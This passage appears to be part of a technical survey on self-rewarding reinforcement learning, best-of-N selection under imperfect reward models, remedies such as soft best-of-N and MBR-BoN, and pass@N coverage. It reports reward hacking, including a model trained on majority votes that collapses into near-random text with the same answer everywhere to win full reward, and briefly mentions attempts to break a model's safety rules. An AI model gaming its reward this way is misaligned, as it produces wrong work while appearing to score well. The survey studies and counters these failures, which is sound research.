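Majority voting, which returns the most common answer among the responses, was better in seven of the nine cases, by up to 18.5 points. The two-token example shows how this can happen if the two sequences that start with A are different derivations of the same correct answer and B is a single derivation of a wrong one. The correct answer has a total probability of 0.6, so a majority vote will usually find it. Raising the sequence probabilities to the fourth power and renormalizing reduces the correct answer's probability to 0.39, because this favors the most likely sequence rather than the most likely answer.

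Majority voting is also a form of sharpening. Its self-reward is the total probability of all responses with the same final answer. This makes it a better guide when a correct solution can be written in many ways, but a program must be able to compare the answers.

Yang and colleagues identify a second problem: the same α can have very different effects on different prompts. For α close to 1, the KL divergence of the power distribution from the base model is about (α−1)²/2 times the variance of the log-probability, which differs widely between prompts. They replace log-probabilities with ranks and stop increasing the weight near the top of the ranking. This method improved on equal votes in five of the nine cases and lost at most one point in the others. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) adapts the exponent instead.

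### Training on votes and confidence

The sharpening theorems assume a fixed self-reward computed from the original base model, but many developers recompute it from the current model during training. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves guarantees for repeated rounds in which the current model's log-probability is the reward. The sharpening compounds quickly over these rounds. If β is 1, the KL penalty applies to the change from the previous round, and each round reaches its exact optimum, then every round squares the model's probabilities, up to normalization, and the exponent on the base model's probabilities reaches 1,024 after ten rounds.

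Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority votes as the reward. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and those that agreed with the most common answer earned a reward of 1. Accuracy on separate test problems peaked at about double the base model's. With two of the three training sets, accuracy matched that of reinforcement learning on correct answers.

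With the third, DAPO, a set of about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Perfect agreement among its answers earns the highest possible reward, even if they are wrong.

Sharpening each prompt separately would not produce this collapse to a single answer across problems, because the likeliest answers to different problems are usually different. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the model's likeliest answer to a prompt toward probability 1, which locks in a mistake if that answer is wrong. But a network shares its weights across problems, so it can learn to give the same answer to all of them, and a reward recomputed from the current model then gives that answer full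 reward. These runs also had a very weak penalty for moving away from the base model, with a coefficient of 0.001.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping early, at the point where accuracy peaks on a small set of problems with known answers. This works, but it means the method needs some outside feedback.

Other groups reward confidence. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that training a model to make its next-token probabilities less spread out improves its reasoning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested two rewards over prolonged training: majority votes and self-certainty, a measure of how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B remained stable with majority votes but collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty. All the other models showed failures. Many of the positive results for self-training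 come from Qwen math models, which already had a strong tendency toward correct answers.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared many such rewards and found the same rise and fall in all of them. They conclude that all these methods sharpen the model's initial preferences, and that the timing of the collapse depends mainly on how well the initial model's confidence matches correctness, rather than on engineering choices. A late collapse predicts that the model will gain more from reinforcement learning with checked answers.

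Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse in their experiments, even when all the initial majority answers were wrong. They therefore recommend self-rewards for brief training on the specific problems a model has to solve. When the training signal instead came from the model checking solutions to problems that are easier to verify than to solve, accuracy kept improving without the usual collapse, though they describe this evidence as preliminary.

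Researchers still disagree about how much wrong votes matter. *Dual Consensus* (2026) warns that wrong answers can dominate the vote late in training, leaving correct answers in the minority, and adds a second stage of voting to counter this. He and colleagues found that training on incorrect majority votes could still improve reasoning. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers a possible explanation, which is that the effect depends on whether the errors across a batch of problems push the model in a common direction. If they do not, they can largely cancel, and a reward that is often wrong on individual problems can still train the model in roughly the right direction.

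## When more samples make answers worse, and what prevents it

Drawing more samples makes best-of-N worse when the responses ranked highest by the proxy are worse than those ranked slightly lower. A reward model can have this fault even if it is accurate on almost everything the base model generates. Several remedies reduce this problem, but most need some true-reward data to set their strength, and their gains over best-of-N with a well-chosen N are usually small.

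### A reward model that fails only at the top

Let r*(u) be the average true reward of responses at proxy quantile u. Suppose

r*(u) = u − 0.8·u^20.

The second term is negligible for most responses, so true reward rises with the proxy up to about the 86th percentile, where it reaches 0.82. It then falls steeply, to 0.2 for the top-ranked response.

If draws never repeat, the quantile of the best-of-N response has density N·u^(N−1), and the average of u^k is N/(N+k). The average true reward is therefore

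N/(N+1) − 0.8·N/(N+20).

| N | 1 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 64 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average proxy quantile | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Average true reward | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

Best-of-N does worse than a single draw from N = 36 onward, even though the correlation between the proxy quantile and the true reward is 0.91 over the base model's draws. This reward model would score well on an ordinary accuracy check using typical responses.

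Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as the true reward and trained smaller proxies on its preferences. For best-of-N, they fitted the gain in true reward as d·(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If the peak is at N = 16, the gain disappears at about 4,200 draws, so the decline is much gentler than in the invented example.

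The quality and amount of the proxy's training data affect the N at which performance peaks. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, which is about the rate at which real annotators disagree. Best-of-N's performance in that experiment declined beyond N = 16. In the paper's own tests, it declined beyond N = 32 when the proxy had little training data.

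### Overestimating the winner is not enough

The highest score among the sampled responses is usually due partly to luck. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. But overestimation does not by itself make answers worse as the number of samples grows.

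Suppose the score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Best-of-100 then selects a response with an average score of 3.55 and an average true reward of 1.77, half as much. The average true reward still rises with N, because responses with higher scores are better on average.

Now suppose that one response in a hundred also gets a large random bonus unrelated to its quality. At small N, such responses rarely appear and selection works well. With 10,000 draws, about a hundred responses get the bonus, and the one with the largest bonus wins. Its true reward is about average, so selection no longer improves on a single draw. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that KL regularization cannot prevent this kind of failure when extreme errors are common enough.

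Best-of-N can fall below the base model, as in the first example, only if the reward model's errors favor bad responses. This can happen when the reward model gives higher scores to long, confident explanations and the longest explanations are more often wrong.

### How many times can true reward turn?

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem, titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", that as N grows, the average true reward either always moves in the same direction or changes direction exactly once. The theorem does not imply that hacking is inevitable, because it allows the true reward to improve steadily.

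The theorem is also too general. It allows any bounded, non-negative true reward, but r*(u) = u − u^10 + 0.2·u^100 is a counterexample. With this reward, the average true reward of Best-of-N rises to 0.53 at N = 3, falls to 0.18 at N = 170, then rises towards 0.20 as N grows. The proof fails because it applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with N.

For best-of-N, the conclusion does hold if r*(u) has a single peak. The average true reward changes with N at the rate

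∫ r*′(u) · (−log u) · u^N du,

where r*′ is the slope of r*. Let p be the quantile of the peak and divide the integral by p^N, which does not affect its sign. Below the peak the slope is positive, and the factor (u/p)^N shrinks as N grows. Above the peak the slope is negative, and the factor grows. So the rate can change sign only once, from positive to negative. If r* rises all the way to the top, the rate is always positive and more samples always help.

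Going from N = 1 to N = 2 changes the average true reward by twice the covariance between the true reward and the proxy quantile. If the two are positively correlated, best-of-2 is therefore guaranteed to beat a single draw on average, but best-of-64 may not.

### Right and wrong answers compete for the top score

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes the same effect for problems with checkable answers, using one score distribution for right answers and another for wrong ones. If a single draw is right with probability p, then N draws contain about N·p right answers and N·(1−p) wrong ones. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest score among the right answers exceeds the highest among the wrong ones. This depends on typical scores when N is small and on the upper tails of the two distributions when N is large.

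This gives four phases.

| Does a right answer usually outscore a wrong one? | Which has the stronger upper tail? | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right answers | Keeps improving |
| No | Right answers | Falls at first, then recovers |
| Yes | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls (reward hacking) |
| No | Wrong answers | Keeps falling |

Suppose that both sets of scores are normal, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for right and wrong answers. The highest of n normal scores is roughly μ + σ·√(2 log n), so a larger standard deviation eventually outweighs any difference in means. Reward hacking occurs if μ_c > μ_w and σ_w > σ_c. Setting the two maxima equal gives a rough turnover point,

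n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2·(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

Yano and colleagues report score statistics for the RAMO reward model on answers that Llama 3 8B gave to GSM8K problems. Right answers have a mean score of −2.8 (variance 0.49), and wrong answers have a mean score of −4 (variance 1.4). If a single problem had these statistics and half its draws were right, accuracy would change as follows.

| N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 1024 |
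|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 65% | 73% | 75% | 73% | 64% | 31% |

Here n* is about 22, somewhat past the peak, but stopping there would lose only a few points. The formula is very sensitive to its inputs. Doubling the gap between the means raises n* from 22 to about 230,000, so a problem can meet the condition for hacking without any decline at a practical N.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Right answers had the higher mean score in 89% of cases, and in 71% the wrong answers also had the larger variance. By this measure, the condition for hacking is usually met. However, real scores are often not normally distributed. On MATH problems answered by the language model Pythia 12B, only 47% of RAMO's sets of right-answer scores passed a goodness-of-fit test for a normal distribution.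 The prediction that accuracy eventually reaches zero also extrapolates far beyond the observed scores.

Even when the right answers have the stronger tail, failures decline more slowly with N under an imperfect reward model than under a perfect one. With a perfect reward model, best-of-N fails only if every draw is wrong, which has probability (1−p)^N. With an imperfect one, normal scores and σ_c > σ_w, the failure rate falls roughly like N to the power −((σ_c/σ_w)² − 1). If σ_c is 20% larger than σ_w, ten times as many draws reduce failures by a factor of less than three, ignoring terms that change more slowly with N.

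### Stopping early without checked answers

Yano and colleagues turn the formula for n* into a stopping rule:

1. After each draw, fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far.
2. Treat the component with the higher mean as the right answers and the other as the wrong answers.
3. If there are at least 32 draws, the lower component has the larger variance, and the estimated n* is no larger than the number of draws, stop.
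4. Return the highest-scoring response drawn so far.

The rule needs no labels, but it assumes that right answers score higher on average. If wrong answers have the higher mean score and right answers have the larger variance, accuracy should recover at large N, and the rule may stop before it does. This happened in only 1.4% of the cases studied.

The table gives accuracy with a budget of 8,192 draws, in percent. Each cell with two numbers shows best-of-8192 first and early stopping second.

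| Reward model | All problems | Problems with reward hacking | Draws saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 37.3, 37.3 | 3.7, 7.9 | 28% |
| Skywork, 4 billion parameters | 37.5, 37.6 | 17.9, 20.0 | 21% |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 39.5, 39.4 | 4.9, 8.6 | 28% |
| Allen Institute for AI, 8 billion parameters | 34.3, 35.0 | 5.7, 11.6 | 32% |

The rule's main benefit is that it reduces the compute needed for sampling. On problems with reward hacking, it recovers only part of the loss. With the smallest Skywork model, it stops at 7.9% on those problems, far below the peak of 16.3% that best-of-N reached at N = 256.

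The column for all problems shows that, for all four reward models, plain best-of-N was more accurate overall at 8,192 draws than at 32, even though its accuracy collapsed on some problems. A benchmark average can therefore hide severe reward hacking on individual prompts, and the single N that is best on average can be far too large for some of them.

### Softer selection

Soft best-of-N selects each response with probability proportional to exp(r̂/β), so a response with an unusually high score is the most likely to be selected but is not guaranteed to be.

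If proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1, soft best-of-N multiplies a response's base probability by at most

N·exp(1/β) / (exp(1/β) + N − 1),

because each of the other N − 1 draws has a weight of at least 1. This limit is never above N or above exp(1/β). For β = 0.5 it stays below 7.4 however many draws there are, whereas the limit for ordinary best-of-N keeps growing. Increasing N at a fixed β therefore cannot make soft best-of-N follow reward errors without limit.

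The protection weakens quickly as β falls, since exp(1/β) is already 148 at β = 0.2. With unlimited draws, soft best-of-N becomes the tilted policy, and the argument used earlier for the chi-squared policy gives

regret ≤ √(C·ε²) + β·log C + ε·exp(1/(2β)).

The second term accounts for selecting too softly and the third for reward errors. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the best β is about 0.18 and the bound is about 0.61, much weaker than the simplified bound of 0.19 for tuned best-of-N. Reducing ε a hundredfold lowers the bound only to about 0.23. Keeping N moderate helps, because N then limits the third term. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* also analyzes the regret of soft best-of-N and concludes that smoothing helps most when the proxy reward is poor.

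In the example with r*(u) = u − 0.8·u^20, suppose the proxy reward is the quantile itself. With unlimited draws, soft best-of-N reaches a true reward of 0.66 at β ≈ 0.15, while ordinary best-of-N falls to 0.20. But ordinary best-of-N reaches 0.67 with only five draws, so soft best-of-N avoids the harm from a large N here without improving on a small one. E_M-regularized best-of-N with M = 4, which chooses at random from the top quarter of a large sample, gives 0.72.

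### Drawing a random number of samples

Khalaf and colleagues propose another variant, best-of-Poisson. It draws a number n′ from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, then runs ordinary best-of-N with N = n′ + 1. Adding 1 ensures that there is always a sample to return.

The winning quantile is at or below t with probability t·exp(−μ(1−t)), so its density is

(1 + μu) · exp(μ(u−1)).

The exponential factor has the same form as the tilted policy for a uniformly distributed reward, and the factor 1 + μu changes slowly by comparison. At the same average proxy reward, best-of-Poisson is at most 0.007 nats further from the base model than the tilted policy. It doesn't require computing Z, and μ is its only parameter.

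The advantage over ordinary best-of-N is small, however, because the same excess for best-of-N is only about 0.02 nats at N = 2, 3 or 4 and shrinks at larger N. Best-of-Poisson also doesn't prevent reward hacking by itself, because it follows the tilted policy for the proxy reward and so reproduces the proxy's mistakes. In the example, its true reward peaks at about 0.66 with an average of six draws and then declines toward 0.20.

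### HedgeTune

HedgeTune, also from Khalaf and colleagues, chooses the setting for best-of-N, soft best-of-N or best-of-Poisson:

1. Collect responses that have both a proxy reward and a true reward. A stronger but more expensive judge can supply the true rewards.
2. Convert each proxy reward to its quantile.
3. Use these pairs to estimate how the average true reward changes as the setting increases.
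4. Find the setting at which the rate of change is zero. For best-of-N, round it to a whole number.

In the example, the condition is 1/(N+1)² = 16/(N+20)², which gives N = 16/3 and rounds to 5. If the curve turns more than once, a zero may be a minimum or a lower peak. One can instead use the same data to estimate the average true reward at every N of interest and choose the N with the highest estimate. Khalaf and colleagues also report that the calculation is numerically unstable for soft best-of-N.

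The first of two tests used 60,000 generated summaries of one Reddit post and reversed the proxy's ranking among the highest scores. Even when only the top 5% were reversed, soft best-of-N with a tuned β achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from around N = 50 onward.

The second test used small proxy reward models trained on the preferences of a larger one, sometimes with a quarter of the labels flipped. For each of 800 prompts, 12,600 responses were scored. When the true reward from best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, tuned soft best-of-N held the peak value at large N. When the proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best setting ignored the proxy and returned a random response. These results support tuning soft best-of-N, but they do not show that it reaches a higher peak than best-of-N with the right N.

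### Modest gains in robot control

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering* tested soft selection in robot control rather than language. A control model generated up to 75 short sequences of actions, and a physics simulator predicted the result of each and scored it for safety and progress. The study left the robot's environment unchanged but introduced errors into the simulator, either by shifting predicted object positions by random amounts of about 10 cm or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

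Over all 60 task cases, best-of-75 helped slightly even with faulty simulators. Safe completion rose from 43.8% with a single proposal to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% when the simulator was accurate. Episodes with safety violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the faulty simulators and to 4.5% with the accurate one. Results on some tasks got much worse. When the task was to hand over a can of soda, safe completion fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75, but the researchers selected this task because it showed the effect, and each figure comes from ten episodes.

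The study also shows why a safety filter may not help. The researchers excluded every proposal that the simulator predicted to be unsafe, then chose the remaining one with the most progress. With position errors, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. More proposals meant more chances of finding an unsafe action that the simulator predicted to be safe, and no rule based on the same predictions could detect the error.

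Soft selection at N = 75 gave these results, each at the most favorable of four degrees of softness.

| Simulator error | Safe completion, ordinary | Safe completion, soft | Violations, ordinary | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Errors in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

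With 600 episodes per setting, a 4.3-point difference in safe completion is about one and a half standard errors, and choosing the best of four settings inflates the difference. Two of the soft selection results also exceed the 49.8% from ordinary selection with an accurate simulator, so the gain may come partly from compensating for weaknesses in the short-term scoring rule rather than for simulator errors.

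Another remedy changed the relative weights of safety and progress. For one group of tasks, new weights fitted to accurate scores raised safe completion at N = 75 from 70% to 86%. Across all 57 cases not used for fitting, they made little difference when the arm responded too strongly and made both measures worse when the arm responded too weakly.

### Preferring typical responses

A different approach is to add a bonus for resembling the other draws. MBR-BoN, the method that Jinnai and colleagues propose, returns the response that maximizes

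r̂(y) + β · (average similarity of y to the N draws).

The similarity is the cosine between two responses' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A β of zero gives ordinary best-of-N, and a very large β returns the most central response in the sample.

Suppose that four of five sampled responses have similarities of 0.9 to one another, and the best of them scores 0.7. The fifth has a similarity of 0.2 to the rest and scores 0.9. Counting each response's similarity of 1 to itself, the average similarities are 0.78 for each of the four and 0.36 for the fifth. Adding β = 0.5 times the average similarity to the score gives 1.09 for the best of the four and 1.08 for the fifth, so the method narrowly selects the typical response. This helps if the unusual response exploits a fault in the reward model, but not if it is the only one with the right answer.

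Jinnai and colleagues prefer this to a KL penalty because a policy that always returns one response y has a KL divergence of −log π_ref(y) from the reference policy, and this value can vary widely for reasons mostly unrelated to quality. Over 128 responses to one prompt, it ranged from 627 to 5,870. KL divergence also ignores similarity between responses, so "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" count as unrelated even though their embeddings are very similar. In their tests, a KL penalty usually failed to improve on best-of-N.

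Experiments on AlpacaFarm and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets tested MBR-BoN with up to 128 samples, using another reward model as the true reward. The proxy reward models were weak, and their rank correlations with the true reward were only 0.32 to 0.40. MBR-BoN beat best-of-N in most settings. Fine-tuning with DPO on the responses it selected also gave better models than fine-tuning on best-of-N's selections.

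The best β ranged from 0.05 to 20, depending on the dataset and the proxy, but about ten development prompts were enough to find a good value. For the OASST proxy, the chosen value on all three datasets was 20, the largest tested. A larger bonus might have done better, which suggests that OASST's scores contributed little. The method compares every pair of draws, so the number of comparisons grows with N², although faster approximations exist.

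Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, explain such penalties as protection against the worst case. For the KL penalty, they apply a known result: the tilted policy maximizes the lowest average reward that could remain after an adversary subtracts an amount Δ(y) from each proxy reward, subject to

E_π_ref[exp(Δ(y)/β)] ≤ 1.

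For a response with base probability p, the adversary can subtract at most β·log(1/p). With β = 0.1, this is 0.23 for a response with probability 0.1 and 0.69 for one with probability 0.001. A bound on mean squared error allows errors of up to ε/√p, which grow much faster as p falls, so the subtraction is too small to protect against errors on rare responses.

The guarantee covers random selection from the tilted policy, but not the version that returns the response with the highest penalized score. Ichihara and colleagues also tried a much simpler adjustment based only on response length, which matched or outperformed the earlier methods in their experiments.

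### Caution: penalizing what the reward model has not seen

Caution, the method of Yu and colleagues, finds and penalizes responses that are unfamiliar to the reward model in five steps:

1. Sample typical responses from the base model. No one has to check whether they are right.
2. Run them through the reward model and record its features, the numbers that one of its internal layers produces.
3. Train a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce these features from the text.
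4. For a new response, measure the predictor's squared error. A large error suggests that the response differs from the training examples.
5. Subtract λ times this error from the proxy reward, and return the response with the highest result.

The idea reverses a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for reaching states where a predictor fails, since those states are worth exploring. Here, prediction error is instead a sign that a score may be unreliable.

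Yu and colleagues tested caution with Llama 3.2 3B and the OASST reward model, using up to 512 samples. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K problems. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, many of them not mathematical. The table gives peak accuracy over all N, then accuracy at N = 512, both in percent.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
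| Best-of-N | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Caution | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Penalty alone, ignoring the reward | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution's peak accuracy is 3.3 points above that of best-of-N, so it beat best-of-N even at the best choice of N. The evidence for InferenceTimePessimism is weaker, because it seldom beat tuned best-of-N. At large N, caution's accuracy still fell 1.5 points below its peak, although the paper describes the improvement as monotonic.

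On the other two datasets, caution reduced the harm from bad scores, but ignoring the reward model entirely worked best. The penalty may also favor correct formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Unlike typical responses in the training set, that solution also failed to give its final answer in the required format.

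The method needs features that reflect what the reward model has learned. When the predictor was instead trained to match the features of a randomly initialized network, the best accuracy at N = 512 was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same experiment. Larger predictors had about half the prediction error of small ones on average but gave lower accuracy, probably because they could reproduce the features of unusual responses too.

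Yu and colleagues prove that caution improves on best-of-N in a simplified model with linear rewards, under strong assumptions. Their main experiments all use the same base model and reward model, so it is unclear how far the gains extend.

### What each remedy needs in advance

| Remedy | Setting to choose | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N with a tuned N | N | True rewards for some responses |
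| Soft best-of-N | β and N | True rewards for some responses; scores on a consistent scale |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ | True rewards for some responses |
| Early stopping by score tails | Minimum number of draws | At least 32 draws; right answers that usually score higher |
| MBR-BoN | β | An embedding model; true rewards for about ten prompts |
| Caution | λ | The reward model's internal features; typical responses for training |

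HedgeTune is not in the table because it is a way of setting N, β or μ from true rewards. A developer who has true rewards can also use them to choose N directly, and every other remedy should have to beat that baseline. The tests above used different tasks, base models and proxies, so the methods cannot be ranked by the size of their gains.

Caution and early stopping don't use labels, but they rely on assumptions that take some labels to check. Caution assumes that unfamiliar responses are the ones with unreliable scores, and early stopping assumes that the scores form two groups with the right answers in the higher one. Caution was fairly insensitive to the penalty's weight on GSM8K, where accuracy at N = 512 stayed between 79.8% and 81.0% when the penalty had anywhere from 60% to 100% of the total weight. The best β for MBR-BoN, however, varied by a factor of 400, so a developer who changes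 the reward model has to tune β again.

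## How much coverage language models have, and whether training can exceed it

None of the remedies for reward hacking can return a right answer that is missing from the N draws. For tasks with right and wrong answers, researchers measure how often one is present with pass@N, the probability that at least one of N responses is correct. If a single draw is correct with probability p, then for that prompt

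pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Pass@N is the accuracy of best-of-N with a perfect reward model. It also measures coverage, because a comparator that samples from the model until it gets a right answer has C = C∞ = 1/p, where p is the probability that a single sample is right.

To estimate pass@N, researchers draw n responses, where n is at least N, and count the c correct ones. They compute the share of groups of N responses that contain at least one correct response, which is 1 − (n−c choose N)/(n choose N). With 2 correct responses among 10, the estimate for N = 5 is 0.78. Putting the observed success rate, p = 0.2, into the formula above gives 0.67. This shortcut underestimates pass@N on average.

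### Why averages over prompts mislead

Suppose that p is 0.5 on 90% of prompts and 0.0001 on the other 10%. Then 50 draws solve about 90% of the prompts, even though the average of 1/p is about 1,000. Bounds that depend on an average like C_cov, which is used for sharpening, can therefore be too pessimistic for most prompts because of a few hard ones.

Using the average of p causes the opposite error: it overestimates coverage. The average is 0.45, and if every prompt had that p, ten draws would solve 99.7% of them. In the mixture, ten draws solve 90% of prompts, and solving 95% takes about 7,000 draws.

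If each draw on a prompt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N draws fail falls exponentially with N. The average over prompts falls more slowly, because hard prompts make up a growing share of the failures. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is 1/(N+1). If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the average failure rate follows a power law for large N, falling in proportion to N^(−b). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that the negative logarithm of the average success rate follows a power law in the number of attempts, both for math problems and for attempts to break a model's safety rules. The way p varies across prompts may explain this pattern.

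### Choosing N for each prompt

If a program can check answers reliably, sampling can stop at the first correct one. In the mixture above, stopping early with a cap of 50 draws solves the same 90% of prompts as always drawing 50, but takes only 6.8 draws per prompt on average. After 20 failures, the prompt is almost certainly a hard one, and the next draw has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Continuing then makes sense only if the answer is worth about 10,000 more draws.

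Without a checker, the program has to decide from the proxy rewards. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, propose a rule with at most two batches:

1. Draw and score a first batch, and estimate the quantile u of its best response among the base model's responses to that prompt.
2. Compute how much m more draws would raise the best quantile on average, which is m/(m+1) − u + u^(m+1)/(m+1).
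3. Subtract the cost of the m draws and of the expected wait, which the time taken by the first batch helps to predict.
4. If the result is positive for some m, draw a second batch of the best size. Return the highest-scoring response from both batches.

Ten more draws raise the quantile by 0.038 on average if u is 0.9, but by only 0.0005 if u is 0.99.

Jacobson and colleagues simulated the rule with stored scores for 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set. With no waiting cost, the rule matched the average quantile of best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer draws. Knowing u exactly would have saved 25.0%. Deciding after each draw could save up to 48.75%, in line with the earlier result that a fixed threshold needs about half as many draws as best-of-N. When waiting had a cost, the rule reduced total cost by between 0% and 28%.

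These savings come from luck in the first batch, not from differences in difficulty. A random draw's quantile is uniformly distributed on every prompt, so this rule treats an easy prompt and a nearly impossible one alike. For right-or-wrong tasks, Jacobson and colleagues suggest using the rewards themselves, but they leave the experiments to later work. An earlier method from Damani and colleagues (2024) does respond to difficulty. It trains a model to predict how much each prompt would gain from more samples, then divides a fixed budget among the prompts. But developers have to retrain this predictor for each new domain or language model.

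### What repeated sampling has measured

The best-known early measurements come from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, who drew up to 10,000 responses per problem.

| Model and task | Solved with one draw | Solved with many draws |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 draws) |
| Pythia 160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 draws) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 draws) |

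The best system of the time solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite in a single attempt. Repeated sampling did not always help, as none of the eight Pythia models solved any programming contest problems even with 10,000 attempts.

High coverage is of little use without a way to pick out the right answer. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 for Llama 3 8B Instruct on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, the largest accuracy gain from choosing answers by majority vote or with a reward model was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

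More recent base models start higher on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The 4-billion-parameter base model solved 10% with one draw and 62% with 256, and the 8-billion-parameter one solved 20% and 68%. Going from 128 to 256 draws still added 9 and 10 percentage points respectively, so coverage had not reached a ceiling.

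These figures depend on the sampling settings as well as the model. Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and, at each step, sampled only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Responses that need a token outside this set can't appear, even though the model gives them positive probability.

### Why pretraining loss can fail to predict coverage

Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref(y) over the training text. One might expect a lower loss to mean better coverage, but the two can disagree, as *The Coverage Principle* shows. Take two models and a set of prompts with one good response each:

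- Model A gives the good response almost every time on 99% of prompts. On the other 1%, the response's log-probability is −1,000. The average loss is about 10 nats.
- Model B gives the good response with probability exp(−7), or about 0.0009, on every prompt. The loss is 7 nats.

Model B has the lower loss, but with 100 draws it produces the good response on only 9% of prompts, compared with 99% for model A. Loss is an average, so a few extreme failures can dominate it. Best-of-N depends on how many prompts have a good response that is too rare to appear in N draws, and the coverage profile measures this.

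A low loss guarantees some coverage. If K is the KL divergence of the training distribution from the model, the coverage profile at N (the miss rate with N draws) is at most K/(log N − 1). But K adds up over tokens. At 0.005 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has a K of 5, and the bound guarantees a miss rate of 5% only at about 10⁴⁴ draws.

Coverage is often much better than this bound suggests. Suppose a response has probability 1 in 10,000 under the data distribution, and the training set has 1,000 examples. The set probably doesn't contain the response, so a model that fits the data exactly may give it probability zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, even though the model misses only 0.01% of the distribution. *The Coverage Principle* proves more generally that a model fitted by maximum likelihood can reach good coverage with far less data than it would need for a low KL divergence,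 and that the bound on coverage does not grow explicitly with response length.

In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than KL divergence did. The main theorem assumes that the model family can represent the true data distribution. Because that distribution is unknown, a developer cannot compute the coverage profile directly, so the paper proposes choosing among saved versions of a model with a tournament of pairwise comparisons.

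### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

In this kind of training, a model samples several responses to each problem, a program checks the answers, and an update makes the correct responses more likely. This has greatly improved accuracy in math and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it lets models solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems their base models could already solve given many attempts.

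In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on math, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 draws per problem. Most of the math models belonged to the Qwen2.5 family and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with few draws, but the base models generally overtook them at tens or hundreds of draws. On Minerva, a set of science and math problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 draws.

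The table follows one training run of Qwen2.5-7B on competition-level math problems. All figures are percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
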